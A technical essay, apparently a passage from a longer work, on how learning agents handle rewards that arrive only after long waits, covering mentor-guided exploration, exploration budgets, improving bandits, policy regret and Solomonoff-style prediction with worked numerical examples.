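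The agent hands control to a mentor for one turn whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. To explore, it also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at turn t, and this handover lasts ln t/(6(1−γ)) turns. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T turns, the agent's prospects are nearly as good as they would be under its best mentor. They assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment and that γ stays fixed. Their safety results protect the agent only if the mentors are safe.

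The mentor doesn't shorten the test. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that the handovers must be about as long as the agent's effective horizon, because a mentor's policy may bring high rewards only after the agent has followed it for a long time. At γ = 0.999, a handover that starts on turn 1,000 lasts about 1,150 turns. If the mentor keeps touching the stove, that is long enough to reach the gold after 500 touches, but the agent still suffers the burns.

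The mentor saves the agent from having to search. Lattimore and Hutter's exploring agent had to find a run of 288 identical moves by tossing coins, while a mentor that knows about the reward can make the run on purpose.

Mentors would also control the agent for most of any realistic lifetime. With this schedule and γ = 0.999, an agent at turn one million hands control to a mentor for about 2,300 turns at a time and acts for itself for about 100 turns in between. It doesn't control more than half of its turns until it is about 70 billion turns old. The guarantee still holds because, as with other agents whose γ is fixed, it hardly depends on the first horizon.

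The problem of long-range confidence also arises here. Suppose that all true rewards are at least 0 and that the agent's prior gives the true environment probability w. On each turn, the agent gives some probability to the reward exactly s turns later being negative or missing. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of these probabilities over all turns is at most s · ln(1/w). If w is 2^(−100), the limit is about 69 for the next turn's reward and 69,000 for the reward 1,000 turns ahead. In a lifetime of T turns, the limit for a reward half a lifetime ahead is about 35T. The sum can't exceed T anyway, so the bound doesn't constrain predictions that far ahead.

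An agent with this kind of prior eventually becomes sure that no future reward will be negative, but Ebtekar and Cohen cite earlier work showing that its confidence may grow more slowly than any computable function. Hutter's simple prior reaches 99% after 98 successes because it allows for few alternatives to "never fails", whereas the prior over all computable environments includes every late change that a program can describe.

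The safety guarantee can stop an agent from running a test of its own. For any event that a short program can recognise, a large enough L ensures that the agent never causes it until a mentor has done so while in control. This protects the agent from simple catastrophes that its mentors would avoid. But a short program can also recognise touch number 501 on the stove, so with a large enough L, the agent won't make that touch unless a mentor has already made it during a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, and that it will miss any result that is beyond its mentors. Such an agent leaves its mentors to decide which long tests are worth running.

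## Setting an exploration budget

An agent without such mentors has to choose its own tests, and a budget is a simple way to limit them. Suppose the designer allows at most εT of total regret, where T is the agent's lifetime and ε is a small fraction. If each test adds cT of regret, the agent can run at most ε/c tests.

With T = 10,000 and ε = 5%, the budget is 500 units of reward. If each turn of testing loses 1 unit, the agent can run five 100-turn tests. A test that takes half the lifetime loses 5,000 units, ten times the budget. Raising T to 1,000,000 makes room for 500 of the short tests, but the half-lifetime test loses ten times the budget at every T. The designer would have to raise ε to 50% to run it even once.

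The budget covers only what the agent loses on claims that turn out to be false. If a claim is true but testing it would have exceeded the budget, the agent's regret may be far above 5%. The two-world proof shows that no policy can keep the loss small in both cases.

### Tests of doubling length

The agent often doesn't know how long a test has to be. The benefit of a new method might appear after three turns or after 300. If each trial has to start from scratch, the agent can run trials of 1, 2, 4, 8 turns and so on. With a budget of 500 turns, the eight trials up to 128 turns use 255. A trial of 256 turns would exceed the budget, so the agent can spend the remaining 245 turns on one last trial.

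This schedule wastes few turns. If the answer takes n turns to appear, the first trial that is long enough lasts fewer than 2n turns, and all the earlier trials together are shorter than that one. The agent has its answer after fewer than 4n turns of testing, if the budget is large enough. If progress carries over from one trial to the next, as it does with the stove, the agent doesn't need separate trials. It can keep touching the stove until it has used up the budget, and 500 touches are enough to find any gold that comes after 499 or fewer.

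The agent has to split its budget among several options. With ten levers, testing each one for 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 turns takes 310 turns in total, and the next round, at 32 turns per lever, would bring that to 630.

An agent that doesn't know its lifetime can budget a share of its current age for testing, instead of εT. It starts a trial only if its total testing will be at most 5% of its age when the trial ends. The 1-turn trial then ends at turn 20, the 128-turn trial at turn 5,100 and the 256-turn trial at turn 10,220. If the agent's life ends at turn 10,000, it has run the same eight trials as an agent that knew T from the start, but it has run them later and had less time to use the results. A trial of L turns ends at an age of about 40L, so the longest trial is never more than about 2.5% of the agent's age, and the agent never runs a test close to half its lifetime.

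Learning theorists use a similar device, the doubling trick, for algorithms that need to know T. The algorithm starts with a guess at the horizon, and each time the game runs longer than the guess, it doubles the guess and starts again. Luo and Schapire (2014), in *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon*, study how not knowing T affects the regret of a learner that divides its bets among N actions each round and then sees the result of every action. When T is known, the learner can keep its regret to order √(T ln N). With the doubling trick, the regret bound grows by a factor of √2 with each run, and the bounds add up to at most about 3.4 times the bound for a single run of T rounds. Luo and Schapire call the trick wasteful because each restart discards everything the learner has learned.

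Luo and Schapire also prove that if an opponent decides when the game ends, every algorithm has some horizon at which its regret is at least √2 times the best possible for a known T, even with only two actions. For a simple game in which exactly one action loses 1 each round, they prove that if chance decides instead, and both sides know the probabilities, the learner does as well on average as if both had known T. This result covers a learner that has a fixed chance 1−γ of dying on each turn, which is one way to interpret a discount factor. However, they warn that the best strategy on average for such a learner can still have a large regret in a particular life.

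So in these problems, an agent that doesn't know its lifetime T does worse by a constant factor, but a test that takes a fixed share of T exceeds the exploration budget even when the agent knows T exactly.

### Many levers that might pay late

The budget gets tighter when there are many options and any of them might pay late. In an *improving bandits* problem, levers improve with use. Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, give an example much like the stove. One of k levers gives 0 for its first T/2 pulls and 1 for each pull after that, and the other levers always give 0. An agent with T pulls in its life can pull only one lever more than T/2 times. If the good lever is equally likely to be any of them, the agent has at most a 1/k chance of finding it. With 100 levers, it can expect at most 1% of the T/2 it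 would get if it knew which lever to pull.

The usual remedy is to assume diminishing returns, the earlier condition that improvement never speeds up. This assumption excludes the lever in the example, but it doesn't make the regret per turn vanish. Blum and Ravichandran show this with two levers, each following one of the two curves that Fiandri and colleagues used for a single uncertain lever. One curve levels off at 1/2 after T/2 pulls, and the other keeps rising to 1.

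Over a whole life, the lever that keeps rising yields about T/2 and the one that levels off 3T/8. If the first lever that the agent pulls more than T/2 times is the one that levels off, it is too late to switch, because the rest of the agent's life would yield only T/8 on the other lever, compared with T/4 on this one. At T = 10,000, the agent ends up with 3,750 instead of 5,000. The first lever to pass T/2 pulls is the wrong one half the time, so the expected regret is at least T/16 for every lifetime T.

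### Curves that stay the same as the lifetime grows

The curves in that example change as T changes. *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016), which introduced the problem, instead fixes the curves and then lets T grow. Its algorithm pulls every remaining lever once per round and makes two estimates of each lever's total reward over a whole life. The low estimate assumes that the lever's reward stops rising immediately. The high estimate assumes that it keeps rising at its latest rate until it reaches the maximum of 1. Diminishing returns guarantee that the true total lies between the two. The algorithm drops a lever when its high estimate falls below another lever's low estimate.

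The total regret is at most kτ, where τ is the number of times the algorithm has to pull each of the k levers to tell the best from the rest. Heidari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can in general improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, and that the regret per turn goes to zero as the agent's lifetime grows, for any fixed set of curves with diminishing returns. The agent can identify a lever with a lower ceiling than the best one after a vanishing share of its life, and pulling a lever with the same ceiling does little harm even if the agent never drops it.

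Suppose one lever's reward always levels off at 1/2 after 5,000 pulls, and the other's always reaches 1 after 10,000, whatever T is. At T = 10,000, the agent's life ends just before the algorithm can tell the levers apart. The agent has pulled each lever 5,000 times and earned a total reward of 2,500 instead of a possible 5,000, a regret of 0.25 per turn. Choosing a lever by coin toss and staying with it would have been better. But at T = 1,000,000, the algorithm drops the weaker lever after 5,001 rounds, and its regret is about 0.004 per turn.

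Heidari and colleagues left open whether any algorithm has vanishing regret per turn without assuming diminishing returns. In their noise-free model, an agent can achieve this by pulling every lever √T times and then staying with the one whose last reward was highest. For large enough T, √T pulls bring each fixed reward curve as close as we like to its ceiling. The lever the agent keeps therefore yields nearly as much as the highest ceiling, and the trial takes up a vanishing share of the agent's life. This is the same √T trial as in the stove example, and it has the same weakness when a life is too short for the trial to reach the reward.

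### From regret to a share of the optimum

If someone can choose the curves after learning T, no agent can guarantee that its regret per turn will vanish, even with diminishing returns. Researchers therefore ask what share of the best possible total an agent can guarantee. They usually state the inverse, the *competitive ratio*, which is the best possible total divided by the agent's expected total in the worst case. In the two-lever example, an agent that stays with one lever for life gets at least 3/4 of the best total, a ratio of 4/3, even though its regret never becomes small.

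Unlike regret, a share changes when we add a constant to every reward. If we add 1 in that example, the agent's worst total becomes 1.375T out of 1.5T, so its share rises from 75% to 92%, even though its behaviour is the same and its regret is still T/8. A share is therefore informative only if a reward of zero means getting nothing, and it makes no sense if some rewards are negative, as burns are.

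*Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) shows how quickly the guaranteed share falls as the number of levers grows. In its example, with k levers and T turns, every lever's reward rises at the same rate, and all but one level off after T/k pulls. With 100 levers and 10,000 turns, the weak levers level off at 0.01 after 100 pulls, while the good one keeps rising to 1. The agent can pull each lever only 100 times on average, so at least one lever gets no more than 100 pulls. If that is the good lever, the agent never receives more than 0.01 per turn, or 100 in total, out of a possible 5,000. The best possible total is therefore at least k/2 times the agent's total, or 50 times in this case.

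Patil and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves a ratio of order k without being given T. In very short lives it can do worse, with a ratio of order k² when T = 2k. Pulling all the levers equally often is much worse, with a ratio between k²/2 and 8k² in general.

The k/2 bound was also stated for algorithms that randomise, but Li (2026) shows in *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* that it doesn't hold for them. The argument for the bound needs an opponent who can work out which lever the agent will neglect and make that lever the good one. An opponent can't do this if the agent picks levers at random.

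### What randomising can achieve

Blum and Ravichandran prove that, in the worst case, an agent that randomises can still expect no more than a share of 3/√k with k levers, or 30% with 100 levers. The weak levers in their example level off later, after T/√k pulls. With T = 10,000 and k = 100, every lever's payoff rises at the same rate to 0.1 over its first 1,000 pulls, and then only one lever, chosen at random, keeps rising to 1.

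There are 100 levers, and the agent has to pull one more than 1,000 times to see whether it is the good one. Each test takes a tenth of the agent's life, so it can test at most ten levers and has at most a 10% chance of finding the good one. Even if we credit it with the full 5,000 whenever it succeeds, this adds at most 10% of 5,000 to its expected reward. Otherwise it gets at most 0.1 per turn, or 1,000 in total, which is another 20%. Its expected reward is therefore at most 30% of 5,000.

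Their algorithm comes within a constant factor of this bound if it is given T and the reward m that the best lever would give on its last pull. It pulls a random lever until the reward on pull t falls below mt/T, then switches to a random untried lever. With diminishing returns, the best lever's reward never falls below this threshold, so the algorithm never switches away from it. A weak lever either falls below the threshold early, wasting little time, or stays above it for t pulls and yields a total of about mt²/(2T) or more.

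If the algorithm doesn't know m, it can spend half its life estimating it, but this adds a factor of log k to the ratio. Li shows that this factor is unnecessary. Li's algorithm picks √k levers at random, divides half the agent's life equally among them, and spends the other half on the lever with the highest last reward. It doesn't compare rewards with a fixed line, so it doesn't need to know m. Its ratio is at most about 7√k.

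The next table gives the expected shares we calculated for four policies with 100 levers and 10,000 turns. In both cases, the good lever's payoff rises steadily to 1.

| Policy | Other levers level off at 0.1 | Other levers always give 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull all levers equally often | 1% | 0.01% |
| Stay with one random lever | 20% | 1% |
| Blum and Ravichandran's rule, with m known | 13% | 99% |
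| Li's rule | 12% | 3% |

When the other levers' payoffs level off at 0.1, the best of the four policies is not to explore, because finding the good lever takes so long that the agent does better to settle for 0.1 per turn. When the other levers give nothing, Blum and Ravichandran's rule drops each of them after one pull and soon finds the good one. Li's rule tries only ten levers, so it usually misses the good one. An agent that knows m but not which case it is in has a clear reason to use Blum and Ravichandran's rule, because it loses a little in the first case and gains a lot in the second.

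None of these rules suits a lever that gives no reward for half a lifetime. Blum and Ravichandran's rule would drop it after one pull. Li's rule would keep it only by luck, because by the end of the trial it would have given the same reward as a worthless lever.

### How early the reward shows

The bound of √k comes from levers that rise in a straight line, which are the slowest to show their worth under diminishing returns. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, measure how much earlier other levers do so. They use an exponent β between 0 and 1 for which every lever's reward f satisfies

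f(t) ≥ f(T) · (t/T)^β for every t up to T.

A straight line needs β = 1, and a smaller β means more of the reward comes early. Blum and colleagues show that the best possible ratio is of order k^(β/(1+β)). The table leaves out constant factors.

| β | Least share of the final reward after 1% of a lifetime of pulls | k^(β/(1+β)) for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 2.5 |

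Their algorithm replaces the straight line in the earlier rule with a curve of the form m(t/T)^α, where α is slightly above β. Weak levers fall below this curve sooner. If β is unknown, the designer can choose α using data from past problems of the same kind. For example, if the levers are settings for training a model, the designer can use old learning curves. A value chosen this way does well on average over such problems but has no guarantee for any particular one.

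Diminishing returns keep β at or below 1. If we let β grow beyond 1, so that levers may pay later and later, the exponent approaches 1 and the ratio approaches k. This matches the case of the lever that pays nothing for T/2 pulls, where the agent could expect at most a 1/k share.

Li proves that when there is no noise, a single algorithm can match the best order for every β without knowing m, β or T. The version for a known T spends half the agent's life on trials. During the trials, it gives each lever a random weight and pulls the lever whose latest improvement, divided by its weight, is largest. It then stays with the lever that has reached the highest reward. When T is unknown, the algorithm repeats these trials in phases that double in length and keeps the levers' progress from one phase to the next.

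A doubling schedule can do badly if its first phase is too long. Suppose there are 100 levers but only ten turns, and one lever gives t on its tth pull while the others give nothing. A schedule whose first phase lasts 20 turns uses all ten turns to pull ten different levers once each. Its expected total is 0.1, while the best possible total is 55, a ratio of 550. With k levers and T turns, a ratio of √k + k/T is achievable up to a constant factor, and here that expression equals 20. A schedule whose first phase lasts one turn avoids this problem.

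Noise makes ignorance more expensive. In Li's noisy model, an opponent fixes errors of up to a given percentage in advance, and these change both what the agent sees and what it receives. If the agent knows neither m nor β, its ratio then has to be worse by a factor that grows like

√((1 + ln k)/ln(e + ln k)).

This is 1.7 for 100 levers and 2.3 for a million, again up to constants. Knowing either m or β is enough to avoid it. So even with noise, the agent's uncertainty about m, β and T matters much less than how late the levers give their rewards.

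### How long to follow each policy

A lever in an improving bandit responds only to pulls of that lever, but other environments, especially those that contain other agents, respond to everything the agent does. In those environments, testing a policy for a single turn can give the wrong answer, because the result still depends on what the agent was doing before.

*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) illustrates this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. On each turn, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent's opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating on the first turn and then copying the agent's previous move.

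Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The table shows the agent's average reward in trials of different lengths.

| Length of trial | Cooperating, after a spell of defecting | Defecting, after a spell of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0 | 5 |
| 2 turns | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 turns | 2.25 | 2 |
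| 100 turns | 2.97 | 1.04 |

With trials of up to three turns, defecting looks better. From four turns on, cooperating does.

De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm follows a policy for one turn the first time it picks that policy, two turns the second time, and so on. For its i-th choice, it picks a policy at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward so far. De Farias and Megiddo prove that the algorithm's long-run average reward matches that of the best policy if the environment is *flexible*. In a flexible environment, each policy's average reward over s turns approaches a limit that doesn't depend on what happened before, with an expected error of at most c/s^τ, where c is a constant and τ is above 1/4.

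The stove is flexible for any fixed number n of touches before the gold. If G = 3, an agent that starts with a cold stove and makes s ≥ n touches averages 3 − 4n/s. With n = 50, the average reaches 2.95 after 4,000 touches. But the constant c is 4n, so it grows with n. If n = T/2, an agent that spends its whole life touching the stove averages only 1.

Some environments are not flexible at all. In another of de Farias and Megiddo's examples, the opponent secretly fixes a string of heads and tails and plays at random while the agent makes its first few moves. If those moves match the string, the opponent becomes predictable and the agent can win on every later turn. Otherwise the opponent plays at random forever. With a string of ten, an agent that guesses has one chance in 1,024. Longer trials don't help with a trap like this, because the agent can't try again.

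De Farias and Megiddo's later paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), compares ways to schedule exploration. If an agent explores in phase i with probability 1/i, it will explore in only about ten of its first 10,000 phases on average, and the number of phases needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. If the probability is 1/√i, the average rises to about 199, and the number of phases needed grows only polynomially. Doing all the exploration first gives the best bound when the number of phases is fixed, but the agent then can't notice later changes. Exploring at a constant rate lets it notice them, but it causes a small permanent loss.

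The trials themselves have to keep getting longer, because a fixed length L leaves a possible shortfall of c/L^τ however many trials the agent runs. A designer who caps the length at L to stay within a budget accepts that possible shortfall. For example, if a stove gives gold after 50 touches but goes cold between trials, a cap of 1,000 turns leaves a possible shortfall of 0.2 per turn. With a cap below 51 turns, no trial is long enough to reach the gold.

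### Opponents with limited memory

Many learning algorithms measure regret differently from how we have so far. They compare the agent with a fixed action on the sequence of rewards that the agent's own behaviour produced. Heidari and colleagues give an example with two levers and T turns, in which the first lever gives i/T on its ith pull and the second always gives 0.1. An agent that always pulls the second lever has no regret in this sense if T is above 10, because the first lever would have given only 1/T on any turn. But the agent collects only T/10 in total, while always pulling the first lever would have given about T/2.

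Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue for *policy regret* in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It compares what the agent received with what it would have received if it had followed the alternative from the start. This is close to the regret we used for the stove, except that their alternatives are limited to repeating one action.

"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" proves that an opponent with unlimited memory can make policy regret grow in proportion to T, the number of turns. The opponent works out which first action the agent is most likely to take. If the agent takes that action, it loses 1 on every later turn, and otherwise it loses nothing. With two actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/2, so the agent's expected policy regret is at least about T/2. As in the heaven and hell example, the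 first action determines all later losses, but here an opponent decides which action is bad, whereas in that example it depends on which of two worlds the agent is in.

If the loss depends only on the current action and the last m actions, the agent can learn. Arora and colleagues take any ordinary bandit algorithm and make it repeat each action for a batch of b turns, with b above m. They then give the algorithm only the average loss of the batch. Earlier actions can affect at most the first m turns of each batch. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret over T turns is at most

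b·R(T/b) + Tm/b + b.

The first term is the ordinary regret over T/b batches, multiplied by the b turns in each batch. The second is the loss from the first m turns of every batch, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. Longer batches shrink the second term but leave the algorithm with fewer rounds to learn from. If R(J) grows like √J, batches of about T^(1/3) turns give a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

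With two actions, a memory of ten turns and R(J) = 3√J, batches of 100 turns limit the policy regret to about 0.13 per turn at T = 1,000,000, and batches of 1,000 turns limit it to about 0.013 at T = 1,000,000,000. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) reports a later lower bound of the same order, T^(2/3), for bandits.

The stove that cools down after one idle turn also has a limited memory. If gold comes after 50 touches in a row, each reward depends on the current action and the last 50. Batches of more than 50 turns are then long enough, and the bound per turn goes to zero as T grows. If gold comes after T/2 touches, m is T/2 and every batch must last more than half the agent's life. The second term alone is then at least T/2, so the bound never falls below 1/2 per turn. The original stove never cools, so its rewards depend on every earlier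 touch. Heidari and colleagues note that improving bandits in general fall outside the limited-memory setting for this reason, so their results need assumptions about the reward curves instead.

Limiting the opponent's memory is not always enough. Nguyen-Tang and Arora study games with many episodes in which the opponent reacts to the agent's whole policy. Even an opponent with no memory can force the agent to play a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length, if the opponent changes how it responds from one episode to the next. If its response to each policy stays the same but differs from policy to policy, the agent may have to try nearly every policy. With two actions, ten states and ten steps per episode, there are 2^100 policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora get regret of order √T by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies.

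*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows unlimited memory but caps the total amount by which the opponent can react to the agent's past at order √T. A penalty for switching actions depends on the agent's past only through its previous action, so it is an easy case for limited memory, but it can exceed this cap.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T result to games in which the agent sees only part of the state. The algorithm follows one policy at a time, for up to 2 episodes, then 4, then 8 and so on. It chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model that still fits the data, and drops the policy early if new data refute that model. Arora shows that the algorithm needs this early stop. The results also cover an unknown lifetime and opponents whose memory fades geometrically. An early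 stop would not limit the burns from a stove that gives gold after T/2 touches, because the favourable model predicts every burn up to that point.

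## Judging an offer that pays only after a long wait

A budget limits how much an agent can lose on tests, but the agent must still choose which tests to run. This choice is hardest when someone else proposes the test and sets its terms. We can treat the stove claim as such an offer, in which the agent is burned for half its lifetime and, if the claim is true, gets gold for the other half.

### Three ways to answer

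An agent that maximises expected reward needs to know only the probability p that the claim is true. The full test gains it (G−1)T/2 if the claim is true and loses it about T/2 if the claim is false, so it should accept when

p > 1/G.

At G = 3, the probability that the claim is true must be more than one in three. Discounting lowers the threshold to about 0.65/G, or 22% at G = 3. If the gold takes n touches instead of T/2, the threshold without discounting is n/(G(T−n)).

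The burns don't change p, but the threshold falls as the agent gets closer to the gold. After 250 burns in a life of 1,000 turns, the agent has 250 burns left and can still hope for as much gold as before, so the threshold has fallen from 1/3 to 1/6. An agent that was right to start therefore has no reason to stop before touch 501.

This rule is weak because the person making the offer chooses G. If G is 1,001, a probability of 0.1% is enough to justify accepting. One defence is a prior under which p falls faster than 1/G, so that the agent refuses every promise above a certain size. A cap on rewards also helps. If no turn can be worth more than ten burns, an agent that gives the claim less than a 10% chance should always refuse.

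An agent that minimises its worst-case regret ignores p and accepts with probability (G−1)/G, as in the two-world proof. If it minimised its worst-case loss instead, it would refuse, since in the worst case there is no gold.

An optimistic agent acts on whichever unrefuted hypothesis offers it the most. Infra-Bayesian haggling, Kosoy's proposal for repeated games, uses such an agent. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the other players will respond. It picks the one under which it could earn the most, excluding any that its experience has refuted and using the prior only to break ties. It then follows the best policy for that hypothesis until something happens that the hypothesis rules out, and chooses again.

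In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an optimistic agent begins by defecting, hoping that the other player will keep cooperating. It lowers its demands as its more ambitious hypotheses fail. Some of its hypotheses are that the other player will cooperate once the agent has played a certain sequence of moves, like a password, so these too offer a reward only after a wait. If each move is one of two actions, there are 1,024 passwords of ten moves, and trying them all takes about 10,000 turns. The reason to accept such a long search is that two optimistic agents may find a good joint outcome that neither would have found by being cautious. So far, this is a conjecture supported by an informal argument.

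The optimistic agent accepts the stove offer for any p above zero. Suppose T is 1,000, the stove never gives gold, and after each failure someone promises that gold will come after half of the remaining turns. The agent burns itself 501 times on the first offer, 250 times on the second, then 125, 63, 31, 16, 8, 4 and 2 times. After nine offers it has spent every turn of its life at the stove. An agent that maximised expected reward and gave each promise a 10% chance of being true would have refused all nine.

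### Why the optimist needs a way back

Under the haggling algorithm, if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, then as γ goes to 1, the agent earns at least as much as the best policy for that hypothesis guarantees. The proof requires every hypothesis to be *resettable*, meaning that the agent can get back to the starting state from any state.

For example, suppose the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever. The optimist defects on its first turn because it first tries the hypothesis that offers the highest reward. By the time it gives up that hypothesis, it can no longer get the steady cooperation that was available at the start. With resettable hypotheses, trying the wrong one first would only waste time.

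The proof also limits how much time the agent can lose to false hypotheses. The agent follows a false hypothesis only while its experience fits it, so whenever it goes round a cycle of states, it earns about what it expected under that hypothesis. It can fall well short only on turns outside such cycles, and the number of those turns is at most about the number of hypotheses times the number of states in the largest hypothesis. For a fixed list of hypotheses, this is a negligible part of a long life.

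The stove that cools down after one idle turn is resettable. But the hypothesis "gold after T/2 touches" has T/2 + 1 states, so the bound on wasted turns grows with the agent's lifetime T. The agent can try every other hypothesis after testing this one, but it has only half its lifetime left to do so.

### Promises in Morse code

In an example from Matolcsi's post on performance guarantees, the agent receives one long offer after another. On each turn it plays X, which causes no loss, or Y, which causes a loss of 1. It then observes a 0, which causes no loss, or a 1, which causes a loss of 10. Its actions don't affect what it observes, so it should always play X. But the agent doesn't know this, and under some of its hypotheses a 0 is more likely after Y.

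The agent experiments and finds no connection. Then it notices that the observations repeatedly spell out a message in Morse code, promising 1,000 turns of 0s if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000. The agent complies and gets nothing. A new message apologises and promises 10,000 turns of 0s for playing Y until turn 10,000, and so on for each power of ten.

Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Matolcsi supposes that for every n, the prior gives a fairly high probability to the hypothesis that messages appear until turn 10^n and that the promise for that turn is then kept. All the other hypotheses make such messages very unlikely. So after reading the message a few times, the agent thinks the current promise has at least a 1/2 probability of being kept.

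Discounting eventually makes the agent stop. Matolcsi pairs a loss of 1 on turn t with a gain of 10 on turn 10t, which the agent expects with probability 1/2. Complying is worthwhile if

10 · ½ · γ^(9t) > 1, or γ^(9t) > 1/5.

Taking logarithms gives t < (ln 5)/(−9 ln γ), which is about (ln 5)/(9(1−γ)) when γ is close to 1. The post reverses the inequality but correctly treats the right-hand side as the turn when the agent stops complying. Since (ln 5)/9 is about 0.179, the agent complies for about 18% of its lifetime. Those turns carry about 16% of the total discounted weight.

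The post nevertheless concludes that the agent plays Y "for most of its life", which doesn't follow from this calculation. It can be true if we take the messages literally, because the agent then has to play Y until the deadline to earn anything. Suppose one promise has just failed on turn a, and the next has its deadline on turn 10a. The agent compares what it loses by playing Y for 9a turns with an even chance of 10a good turns afterwards. It accepts if a is less than about 18% of its lifetime, and once it starts, it has no reason to stop early. Its last period of compliance therefore ends somewhere between 0.18 and 1.8 lifetimes, depending on where the powers of ten fall.

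| Lifetime | Complies until, pairing turn t with turn 10t | Complies until, taking the messages literally | Share of discounted weight, taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | turn 179 | turn 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | turn 894 | turn 1,000 | 18% |
| 6,000 | turn 1,073 | turn 10,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | turn 1,788 | turn 10,000 | 63% |

On either reading, the agent's regret stays well above zero however long it lives.

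Each hypothesis in this class has one fixed deadline and no trap, so none is dangerous on its own. The class is learnable, even though at every lifetime it contains a promise whose deadline is within an order of magnitude of that lifetime. The class with "gold after n touches" for every n is similar, and there the regret in any one world eventually goes to zero. The outcome here is worse, because the regret never vanishes in the world with the false messages. That world is also fixed, but it isn't in the agent's class, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

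An agent that allowed for liars would do much better. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that no promise is ever kept, and spreads the other half so that, if any promise is kept, the first one kept has a 1/N chance of being the Nth or later. After k broken promises, it gives the next one a probability of 1/(k+2)², which is 25% for the first promise, 11% for the second and 6% for the third. A very long-lived agent should accept only if the probability is at least 10% for the first promise and 9% for each later one. If every promise is broken, the agent therefore accepts the first two and ignores the rest, losing 10,000 units, or 0.1% of a life of ten million turns.

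Using laws instead of environments doesn't remove the problem. If the only laws that account for the messages also require Murphy to keep the promises, the agent reasons that a Murphy free to choose every observation would have sent only 1s. It concludes that one of these laws must bind Murphy, and plays Y.

### Would a simplicity prior help?

A prior that favours promises in Morse code seems contrived. The obvious alternative is Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by considering all the computer programs that could produce it and giving shorter ones more weight. A program that rewards the agent for obeying the message shouldn't be much shorter than one that rewards it for doing the opposite, so the two should roughly cancel out.

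The closest result concerns prediction without actions. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider sequences in which only some bits follow a computable pattern. For example, every even bit might be 0 while the odd bits spell out, in Morse code, a warning that some later even bit will be 1. Each time a warning proves false, a new one names a later bit. They prove that the probability that normalised Solomonoff induction gives to the correct value of the patterned bits goes to 1, whatever the other bits are.

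They argue that any program that breaks the pattern has a first error, and someone who knows the pattern can cut off the program's output there. The programs that break the pattern at a given point therefore have about as much weight in total as the programs that print the string up to that point and stop. As the string grows, this weight becomes negligible compared with the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the string.

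Normalisation matters because some programs stop or run forever without printing another bit. The unnormalised predictor treats their weight as the probability that the sequence ends. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which each even-numbered bit equals the bit before it, but this probability keeps returning to a high level. As a result, the predictor's probability for the correct even-numbered bit never converges to 1.

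They left open how fast the normalised predictor learns. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) show that it can learn slowly enough to matter for long promises. The predictor's error is the probability it gives to the wrong value. On an ordinary computable sequence, the errors add up to a finite total, roughly proportional to the length of the shortest program for the sequence. When arbitrary bits are mixed in among patterned ones, the error on the patterned bits still goes to zero, but they prove that the total of these errors can be infinite. For some sequences, the total over the first N bits is at least of order log N/log log N for infinitely many N.

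So a predictor can be nearly certain about tomorrow and still unsure about the next thousand days, as happens with Laplace's rule.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with two people who both watch the sun rise every day. One of them also receives daily messages from a black box with no known connection to the sun. That person may come to strongly expect that the sun will one day fail to rise, even though the probability they give to this happening the next morning keeps falling towards zero. The other person becomes confident that the sun will always rise. Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that message sequences with this effect are incomputable, and that any computable random source has probability zero of producing one. A liar with an ordinary computer therefore could not send such messages forever, but the result shows that accurate short-range predictions don't guarantee sound judgement about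 a distant deadline.

Lattimore and colleagues also asked what happens when the pattern is random, such as when each even bit is 0 with probability 80%. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, answers this for a different predictor. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of programs that may consult the oracle, and it randomises where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. A predictor with such an oracle can include a hypothesis that gives 0 an 80% chance on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the rest. The predictor can't do much worse than any of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to 0 on even bits has to approach 80%.

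Kusum's bound on the expected total squared error is proportional to the length of the rule's description. For a rule of 100 bits, leaving out a constant, the expected total is at most about 35, and the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. The question remains open for ordinary Solomonoff induction.

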